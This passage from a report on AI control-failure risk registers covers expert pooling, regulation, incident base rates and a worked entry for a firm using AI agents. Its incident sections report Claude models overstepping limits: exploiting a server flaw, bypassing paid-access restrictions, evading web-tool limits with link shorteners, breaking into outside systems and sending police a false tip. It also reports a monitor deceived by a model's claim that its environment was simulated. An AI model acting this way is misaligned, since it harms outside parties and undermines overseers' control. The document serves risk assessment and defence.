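For experts who have judged the same evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling. The analyst takes the geometric mean of the five C values, does the same for N and I, and rescales the three means to add up to 1. This gives 1% for C, 28% for N and 71% for I. The panel's Belief in a failure is therefore 1% and its Plausibility is 72%.

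The brief also describes two rules for experts with independent evidence. Both multiply the experts' numbers and set aside contradictory combinations, such as one expert's certainty of failure and another's certainty of no failure. Dempster's rule then rescales what remains, while Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance.

| Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pooling | 1.0% | 72% |
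| Dempster's rule | 3.6% | 22% |
| Yager's rule | 3.3% | 29% |

The choice of rule also matters here, and Lohn calls the variety of possible results an important shortcoming. Dempster's rule can go badly wrong if the analyst treats the experts as fully reliable, because it then counts every low answer as additional evidence against a failure. In that case, the five answers combine to about 1 in 20 million.

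The width of the range is also a poor measure of the experts' disagreement, because it mostly reflects the analyst's opinion of them. Raising the assumed reliability from 30% to 60% lowers the Plausibility under logarithmic pooling from 72% to 44%, although the experts' answers have not changed. And if all five had said 3.3%, the method would give a Belief of 1% and a Plausibility of 71%, almost the same as for the split panel.

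The idea is more useful if the analyst puts the questions to the experts directly. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen (C) and that it won't (N). An expert who has studied a weak system thoroughly might say 30%, with C = 0.3 and N = 0.7. Another who knows almost nothing about the system might also say 30%, with C = 0.003 and N = 0.007. The firm should repair the system in the first case and pay for an investigation in the second, but it can't tell the two cases apart if it records only the 30%.

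### Decisions still need a trade-off

The firm must eventually decide whether to buy the monitoring tool, which costs $200,000. With a Belief of 1% and a Plausibility of 72%, the expected loss lies between about $96,000 and $7.2 million, so someone has to choose how much weight to give the upper end. A weight of 1.5% is enough to justify the purchase at this price, so most firms would buy. If the tool cost $3 million, the weight would have to be 41%.

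But if the firm multiplies a weighted average of 1% and 72% by a loss, it is using that average as a probability, whatever it calls it. The firm also has to compare this risk with fire and fraud when it divides its budget, and it can't do that with a range alone. Lohn's case doesn't really depend on denying this, since the brief's aim is to describe and communicate risk better, and it makes no claim of greater accuracy.

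Often the firm can avoid the argument by following Karger's advice and running the calculation with each expert's figure. If the tool removes the whole risk, it is worth buying on all five experts' figures when it costs less than $50,000 a year, and on none of them when it costs more than $3 million. Pooling matters only between those prices. At $200,000, the tool is worth buying on two experts' figures, not worth buying on two others, and breaks even on the fifth.

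The firm can then compare the costs of being wrong. If it skips the tool and 8.7% was the right figure, it is worse off by an expected $670,000. If it buys the tool and 0.6% was right, it has wasted about $136,000. This is a fair reason to lean towards buying, and one the board can follow, though it doesn't prove that the higher figure is correct.

### What the register should store

For an entry that feeds an expected-loss calculation, the arithmetic mean is probably the easiest rule to defend. It is easy to interpret, the averaged probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up correctly, and a minority's high estimates still raise the result. The median did well in the 2022 tournament and describes typical opinion better, so it is worth recording alongside the mean. Extremising needs a base rate and separate sources of evidence, and a company panel will rarely have either.

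The register should record the pooling rule, the date the firm chose it, and any exponent, trimming or treatment of zeros. It should also give the spread next to the pooled figure, worded so that readers don't mistake it for a confidence interval: "Five experts; answers from 0.5% to 30%; median 2%; mean 8.7%." With only five people, the lowest and highest answers are clearer than percentiles.

The firm should also keep every expert's answer and reasons, using codes instead of names if naming the experts would make them less candid. The individual answers can't be recovered from the pooled figure. Suppose the expert who said 30% was worried about a single access control, the firm repairs it in March, and that expert now says 5%. The analyst can then recalculate the mean, which falls from 8.7% to 3.7%. An auditor who dislikes the arithmetic mean can apply another rule to the same answers, and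 the firm can score each expert's forecast at the end of the year.

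## A worked register entry for a company that deploys AI agents

The main AI laws and risk standards do not require a company to state the probability of an AI control failure as a number. A company that keeps a record of its experts' answers, their reasons and the rule used to combine the answers therefore does more than these laws and standards require.

### Who asks for an estimate

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only developers of models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has such risk. Loss of control is one of the four systemic risks that Murray and colleagues list from the Code, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological,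 radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must model each risk and estimate its probability and severity, but they may give the estimate as a word, a score or a percentage.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk and summarise the results of their assessments. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only certain kinds of incident, including a model evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

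Two general standards are voluntary and open to any organisation. Under ISO 31000, the international guideline on risk management, organisations should consider the likelihood of events and their consequences, in words or numbers. Touzet and colleagues find it less relevant to society-wide AI risk because it concerns an organisation's own objectives, but a company register covers risks to those objectives. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute, calls for organisations to document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact they identify, drawing on evidence such as past uses and public incident reports.

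| Document | Who it covers | What it asks about likelihood | Number required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | signatories that develop the most powerful models | an estimate for each systemic risk | no |
| SB 53 | developers of the largest models, with extra duties for big companies | a published method and summaries of assessments | no |
| ISO 31000 | any organisation, voluntarily | analysis of likelihood and consequences | no |
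| NIST framework | any organisation, voluntarily | documented likelihood of each identified impact | no |

A company that only deploys another firm's model is outside the first two rows, and its $10 million failure would be a hundredth of California's financial threshold. The people pressing it for a number are its own board, its insurer and anyone who has to decide whether a safeguard is worth the money.

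### How a leading developer states its own risk

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes regular risk reports and states its conclusions in words. In February 2026, it rated the overall risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic called the risk from a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August, the rating for misalignment had become "low", which Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, described as a downgrade of the February verdict.

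Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document, splits the risk into parts, as SaferAI does, but rates them in words. It rates undetected severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader who takes these ratings to mean 1% and 70% gets a 0.3% chance of unmitigated harm, while one who takes them to mean 10% and 55% gets 4.5%, fifteen times as high.

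Outside review helps only partly with this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but made no redactions. A second team had much wider access to company data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). That team thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but the two may have meant different probabilities by "low".

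Anthropic's documents for investors have the same limitation. According to SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026), the company warned that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, one of the company's safety researchers, put the chance that AI "could kill humans" within a decade above 10%, but that wording doesn't specify how many humans.

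A customer can't use any of this to calculate the likelihood of a $10 million failure in its own business, but it can still learn a lot from Anthropic's accounts of what went wrong.

### What the incident records count

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) disclosed four kinds of unintended action by Claude. It exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

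These examples show how agents fail, but a base rate also needs a denominator, the number of times a failure could have happened. Two other disclosures provide one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of hacking tests at Britain's AI Security Institute. In September, Anthropic described two searches of its own records for cases where Claude had broken into outside systems. The first covered 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, involving six runs. The second covered 481 million transcripts and found the same three incidents and one more run.

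| Record | Runs with a serious unauthorised action | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute's tests | 9 | 43 runs | 21% |
| Anthropic's first search | 6 | 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's second search | 7 | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |

The second and third rows describe nearly the same events, but their rates differ by a factor of about 2,900. The search behind the second row covered hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, while the search behind the third added huge numbers of training runs and other records where a break-in was much less likely. The top row comes from an unusually risky set-up, with internet access on and the normal cyber safeguards off. The estimate is rough even for that set-up, since 9 in 43 is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 35%.

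None of the three rates describes a commercial agent that pays suppliers. A firm should count its own agents' tasks and unauthorised actions, and use outside records mainly to learn what to look for.

### Why the counts are too low, and sometimes too high

On 18 July 2026, a Claude model that was practising tasks on randomly chosen webpages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police learned of it 81 days later, when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website had marked the tip as spam. If Anthropic had not found the tip and disclosed it, no public record would include the case.

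Developers can miss cases too. In its first search, Anthropic overlooked a set of transcripts that contained the fourth break-in. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally run automated reviews after the fact and on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. An incident therefore has to pass several filters before an outsider can count it.

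Published incidents = actual incidents × share reviewed × share recognised × share published

With invented shares of 20%, 70% and 50%, only 7% of incidents become public, and each published case stands for about 14 real ones.

Other records contain entries that aren't failures. The OECD's monitor collects AI incidents and hazards from the news, and one of its entries, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), logs press coverage of a risk report. A rising count in such a database may mean that journalists are writing more about AI.

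A falling count can also mislead. After the October disclosures, Anthropic cut live web access for all its internal tests (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). If next year's reports contain fewer false tips to police, the main reason may be that the models could no longer contact them.

### No failures in 40 firm-years

Losses of $10 million are harder to overlook, because auditors and insurers notice them. Suppose a trade association asks 20 companies that use AI agents in similar ways whether they had such a control failure in 2025 or 2026, and all of them say no. That gives 40 firm-years without an event.

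A record of no failures over 40 independent firm-years doesn't show that the risk is zero. If the annual probability of failure is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)⁴⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 7.2%, so a clean record would be surprising if p were any higher. A common shortcut, the rule of three, approximates this upper 95% bound by dividing 3 by the number of firm-years, which gives 7.5%.

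The bound is a ceiling, so it shouldn't go in the likelihood column. For a best estimate, the analyst needs a prior, a starting belief to update with the data. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for rare events, in effect adds half a failure to the record.

0.5 / 40 = 1.25% a year

Another common prior is equivalent to one whole imaginary failure and gives 2.5%. If the monitoring tool in the running example prevents every such failure, it pays for itself when the probability is above 2%. Two reasonable priors therefore lead to opposite decisions, because forty firm-years is not much evidence about an event this rare.

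The evidence is weaker still because the agents keep changing. In September, Anthropic re-created one of its break-ins as a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models about 30% of the time. The next model could just as well be worse, and a record from 2025 mostly describes models that companies have since replaced. The 20 companies may also rely on the same two or three developers, in which case their clean records are not fully independent evidence.

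An analyst can allow for this by counting older or less complete records as fewer years.

| Assumption | Effective firm-years | Upper 95% bound | Estimate with Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts in full | 40 | 7.5% | 1.25% |
| Each firm-year from 2025 counts as a quarter | 25 | 12% | 2.0% |
| The same, and only 80% of failures would come to light | 20 | 15% | 2.5% |

The discounts are judgments, and the analyst should record them. The third row seems the most realistic, so the entry below uses a base rate of 2.5%.

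### SHELF and the seismic study levels

Another method is SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, developed by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley. Experts first study a dossier of evidence and privately give a range and a middle value for an unknown quantity. A facilitator fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers and shows the group all the distributions. The experts then discuss their differences and agree on one distribution that a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, even if some of them don't believe it themselves.

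The impartial observer lets an expert accept a wide curve without giving up a personal view, but it has drawbacks when the panel is split. A single smooth curve can hide that nobody held the middle position, and a forceful colleague can sway the group. The choice of curve also affects the answer. If the group agrees on a median of 2% and a 95th percentile of 20%, and the facilitator fits a lognormal curve (a common shape with a long upper tail), the mean is 5.3%. The expected-loss calculation uses that mean, even though the experts never discussed it.

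The seismic study levels are a guide to how much effort a question deserves. In the 1980s, two large studies of earthquake risk at nuclear plants in the eastern United States produced very different average results, partly because they treated outlying expert opinions differently. In 1997 the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, supported by American regulators and the power industry, proposed four levels of study.

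1. A small team reviews the literature and makes the assessment itself.
2. The team also contacts outside specialists to understand their data and models.
3. The team holds formal workshops where specialists defend competing models, and peer reviewers follow the work throughout.
4. A panel of experts evaluates all the models, each expert gives a separate assessment, and a facilitator combines them.

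The upper levels can take years and cost millions of dollars. The aim at every level is to represent the range of views that informed specialists could defend, whether or not they agree. The committee also separated two roles that company meetings usually mix up: a proponent, who argues for one model, and an evaluator, who weighs all of them. The same person can fill both roles, but only at different times.

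### Choosing a protocol

The group sizes and times below are typical and vary a lot in practice.

| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF | Classical Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | ten to several hundred, and a coordinator | 5 to 15, and a facilitator | 4 to 8, and a trained facilitator | 5 to 20, and a statistician |
| Time | weeks or months, a few hours per expert | two days to eight weeks | one or two days together, after preparation | up to a day per expert, after weeks of writing seed questions |
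| Output | group averages and comments | separate final answers and a pooled figure | one agreed distribution | a distribution weighted by test scores |
| Evidence | usually beats a plain average, but not other structured methods | good results on questions that resolve within months | wide use in medicine, few checks against known answers | 49 studies, scored on seed questions |
| Fit for a rare event | good for collecting scenarios, weak at settling misreadings | good, because discussion exposes misreadings and the dissent survives | fair, but the agreed curve can hide a split | good at exposing overconfidence, unproven on disasters |

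IDEA is the best fit for a firm with modest means because it needs few people and keeps every expert's answer on file. The firm can add seed questions from the Classical Model and the separation of roles from the seismic studies. On the scale used in those studies, the combined process falls somewhere between levels 2 and 3, which seems about right for one of the firm's most serious risks, while a minor risk such as a lost laptop needs level 1 at most.

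### Running the panel

An invented wholesaler has 150 AI agents that order stock, pay suppliers and change its software. Early in December 2026, a risk analyst writes down the event, the rule for combining answers and the rule for excluding anyone, and sends them to the internal auditor, who records the date. The combining rule is the arithmetic mean with equal weights and no trimming. The entry will also show the median and every individual answer.

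The panel has five members: an internal auditor (A), a security engineer (B), a payments manager (C), an outside incident-response specialist (D) and an engineer who maintains the firm's access controls (E). A different auditor holds the rules. The manager in charge of the agents gives evidence but doesn't vote, and the analyst facilitates.

Each expert first answers 15 seed questions from the firm's unpublished 2026 logs, giving a 90% range for each. The analyst excludes anyone whose ranges miss at least eight of the 15 answers, and all five experts pass. This rule would exclude a well-calibrated expert about once in 30,000 tests. It would exclude someone whose ranges miss 30% of the time in 5% of tests, and someone whose ranges miss 60% of the time in 79% of tests. Excluding everyone with a statistical accuracy below 0.05 would be too strict, because about three-quarters of the experts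 in Cooke's database would fail, which would leave perhaps one person on a panel of five.

The four-page briefing contains the permission list, the number of agents and tasks, the actions that the permission system blocked, the current safeguards and short accounts of incidents elsewhere. Experts don't see the 2.5% base rate until they have given their first answers, so that they don't copy it. They give their answers both as a number of failures among 1,000 similar firms and as "1 in X", and the analyst queries any large difference between the two.

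The experts' first answers are 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 40%. In a two-hour meeting, each expert argues as a proponent, and the facilitator then asks everyone to evaluate all the arguments.

- A, B and C rely on an autumn security test in which no agent got past the permission system. A adds that payments above $50,000 need a person's approval, so a $10 million loss would take at least 200 payments.
- C had assumed that the 24 hours ran from discovery, and had also counted failures by suppliers' agents, which the definition excludes. Starting the clock at the action gives staff less time and so raises C's estimate slightly, but leaving out the suppliers' agents lowers it by much more, and C ends at 2%. An anonymous questionnaire would probably have missed both mistakes.
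- D has seen ordinary software errors run unnoticed over long weekends at other companies, and doubts that staff would react faster to an agent.
- E reports that several agents share an account that can raise the payment limit. The autumn test didn't cover it. B describes a second check that might block such a change, but nobody has tested that either.

The final private answers are 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 30%, and their mean is 8.7%. If the whole exercise takes 120 hours at an average of $150 an hour, it costs $18,000, less than a tenth of the monitoring tool's annual cost.

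### Setting the answers against the base rate

The panel's mean is about three and a half times the 2.5% base rate but below the 15% upper bound. The record of no failures fits some experts' answers better than others. If each expert's figure applied to a typical firm, the chance of seeing no failures in 20 effective firm-years would be as follows.

| Annual probability | Chance of no failures in 20 firm-years |
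|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 30% | 0.08% |

E's 30% would be implausible for a typical firm, but E gave it for this firm because of its unusual shared account. D's argument about slow staff would apply to almost any firm, so the record is mild evidence against it, and D should have to explain why this firm is worse than the other 20.

The analyst shows the panel this table before the second round and lets the experts decide how to use it. Averaging their final answers with the 2.5% would count the same record twice.

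### Likelihood before and after safeguards

Many registers include an "inherent" likelihood, which assumes no safeguards. For AI agents this is nearly meaningless, because no sensible firm would give 150 agents unlimited access to its bank account, and there is no data on one that did. A better "before" figure assumes the safeguards in place on the first day of the period. The panel's 8.7% is such a figure. It already accounts for the permission system and the payment limit, so multiplying it by the chance that the permission system fails would count that system's effect twice. The 2.5% base rate also reflects safeguards, because the other firms had them too.

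The firm is considering repairing the shared account and adding the monitoring tool. Suppose the tool's seller reports that it stops 90% of serious unauthorised actions in tests. The firm shouldn't cut its 8.7% estimate by 90%, because its present safeguards may already stop many of the same actions. Out of 100 such actions, those safeguards might stop 80. If the tool alone would stop 90, and 78 of those are among the 80, it would stop only 12 of the 20 that now get through, or 60%.

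Anthropic's experience supports this caution. When it tested its safeguards against three of its models' break-ins, the classifiers that block dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two. A separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because it accepted the model's statements that the environment was simulated. A buyer should ask whether the tool relies on the agent's own explanation of its actions.

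The analyst therefore asks each expert what share of the remaining expected failures the tool would stop, and how the repair would change their answer.

| Expert | Now | Share the tool would stop | With the tool | With the repair | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 80% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| B | 1% | 70% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.3% |
| C | 2% | 60% | 0.8% | 2% | 0.8% |
| D | 10% | 60% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
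| E | 30% | 30% | 21% | 5% | 2% |
| Mean | 8.7% | 60% | 5.2% | 3.7% | 1.4% |

The experts' average probability of failure with the tool is 5.2%. Multiplying the two means (8.7% × 0.4) would give only 3.5%, because E, the most worried expert, also trusts the tool least. E thinks an agent using the shared account could alter the logs that the tool reads, but expects the tool to stop 60% of failures once the account is repaired.

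The repair should come first because it is cheap and reduces the risk more than the tool does. With the repair in place, the tool lowers the mean by a further 2.3 percentage points, which is worth about $226,000 a year against a price of $200,000. The tool is therefore only just worth buying, and a board that trusts the median more than the mean could reasonably decline it.

Neither addition will be in place on 1 January. If both start on 1 April, the firm spends a quarter of the year at the old level of risk. Assuming each expert's failure rate is constant within each period, the mean probability for 2027 is 3.4%. The 1.4% figure applies only to a full year with both additions in place.

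### The finished entry

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, an AI agent deployed by the firm takes an unauthorised action that staff do not stop within 24 hours and that costs over $10 million. The 24 hours run from the action. The permission list in force at the time decides what is unauthorised. Repairs, compensation and lost sales count until 30 June 2028. |
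| Likelihood with safeguards of 1 January | 8.7% (mean). Five experts; answers 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 30%; median 2%. |
| Likelihood with planned safeguards | 3.4% for 2027 if both work from 1 April. Answers from 0.2% to 9.9%; median 1.1%. |
| Impact | At least $10 million. Expected loss at least $870,000 now and $344,000 under the plan. |
| Base rate | About 2.5% a year, from no known failures in 40 firm-years, which the analyst counted as 20. Upper 95% bound 15%. Used as a check and not averaged in. |
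| Dissent | E expects a failure through the shared account, which the autumn test did not cover. D expects staff to react slowly. A, B and C all rely on the autumn test; counting them as one voice raises the 8.7% to 13.7%. |
| Assumptions | No more than 200 agents. Payments above $50,000 need a person's approval. No change of AI model without a new security test. |
| Safeguards already counted | Permission system, payment limit, daily review of logs. Do not deduct these again. |
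| Planned response | Repair the shared account and test the second check by 31 March. Start the monitoring tool on 1 April. Rehearse shutting down all agents twice a year, once at a weekend. |
| Owner | Chief information officer, who can revoke any agent's access. |
| Method | IDEA protocol, two rounds, 15 seed questions as a screen, equal weights. Rules fixed on 7 December 2026. Answers and reasons on file under codes. |
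| Next revision | 31 May 2027, with new seed questions. |
| Events that bring revision forward | A new model or supplier; wider permissions; more than 200 agents; an unauthorised action that lasts over four hours, whatever it costs; a failed safeguard test; a missed repair date; a similar failure at a comparable firm. |

The four-hour trigger is meant to catch near misses, which will be far more common than $10 million losses, so the firm will learn from them sooner. Under the last trigger, one failure among the comparable firms would triple the base rate from 2.5% (0.5/20) to 7.5% (1.5/20).

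The board may want a score for its risk matrix. On the British scale, the entry moves from 4 to 3 under the plan.

### How a government's entry would differ

A ministry writing an entry for society-wide loss of control could keep most of these fields but would have to fill them in differently. The event might be "Before the end of 2031, AI systems operate outside anyone's control for at least 90 days, despite a national government's attempts to stop them." The owner would be a minister, and many of the safeguards would belong to foreign companies. There are no comparable countries whose incident-free years could supply a base rate, and the absence of such an event worldwide so far is weak evidence about systems that don't exist yet.

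The panel would need to be larger and include committed sceptics as well as worried specialists, with separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress. The stakes would justify something like a level 3 seismic study, though one that took three years would be out of date when published. The entry should lead with the range, because a mean of estimates running from far below 1% to 50% would mostly reflect who was invited to the panel.

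The British system's rules make such an entry difficult. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), the classified assessment behind the national register excludes emerging risks that lie beyond a two-year horizon or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The short horizon excludes far more than the likelihood floor, which probably isn't the obstacle. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of human extinction through AI by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year at a constant rate, and loss of control is a broader event than extinction.

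Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments focus less on how likely scenarios are and instead list varied scenarios and ask which government capabilities each would require, such as the power to make a cloud provider shut down a rogue model. In their pilot, some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated, and none of the 12 had a substitute. Coordination within government and joint action with other countries were useful under most of the decision rules they tried. The researchers treat these results as tentative because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

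This is a good way to find gaps that need filling whatever the odds, but setting a budget still requires probabilities. Counting the share of scenarios in which a capability helps gives every scenario the same weight, so splitting one scenario into three would triple its influence, much as extra boxes do in a questionnaire. A treasury choosing between funding a shutdown power and flood defences also needs to estimate how likely each is to be used. A government entry could sensibly give the range of expert estimates in one field and the missing capabilities in the next.
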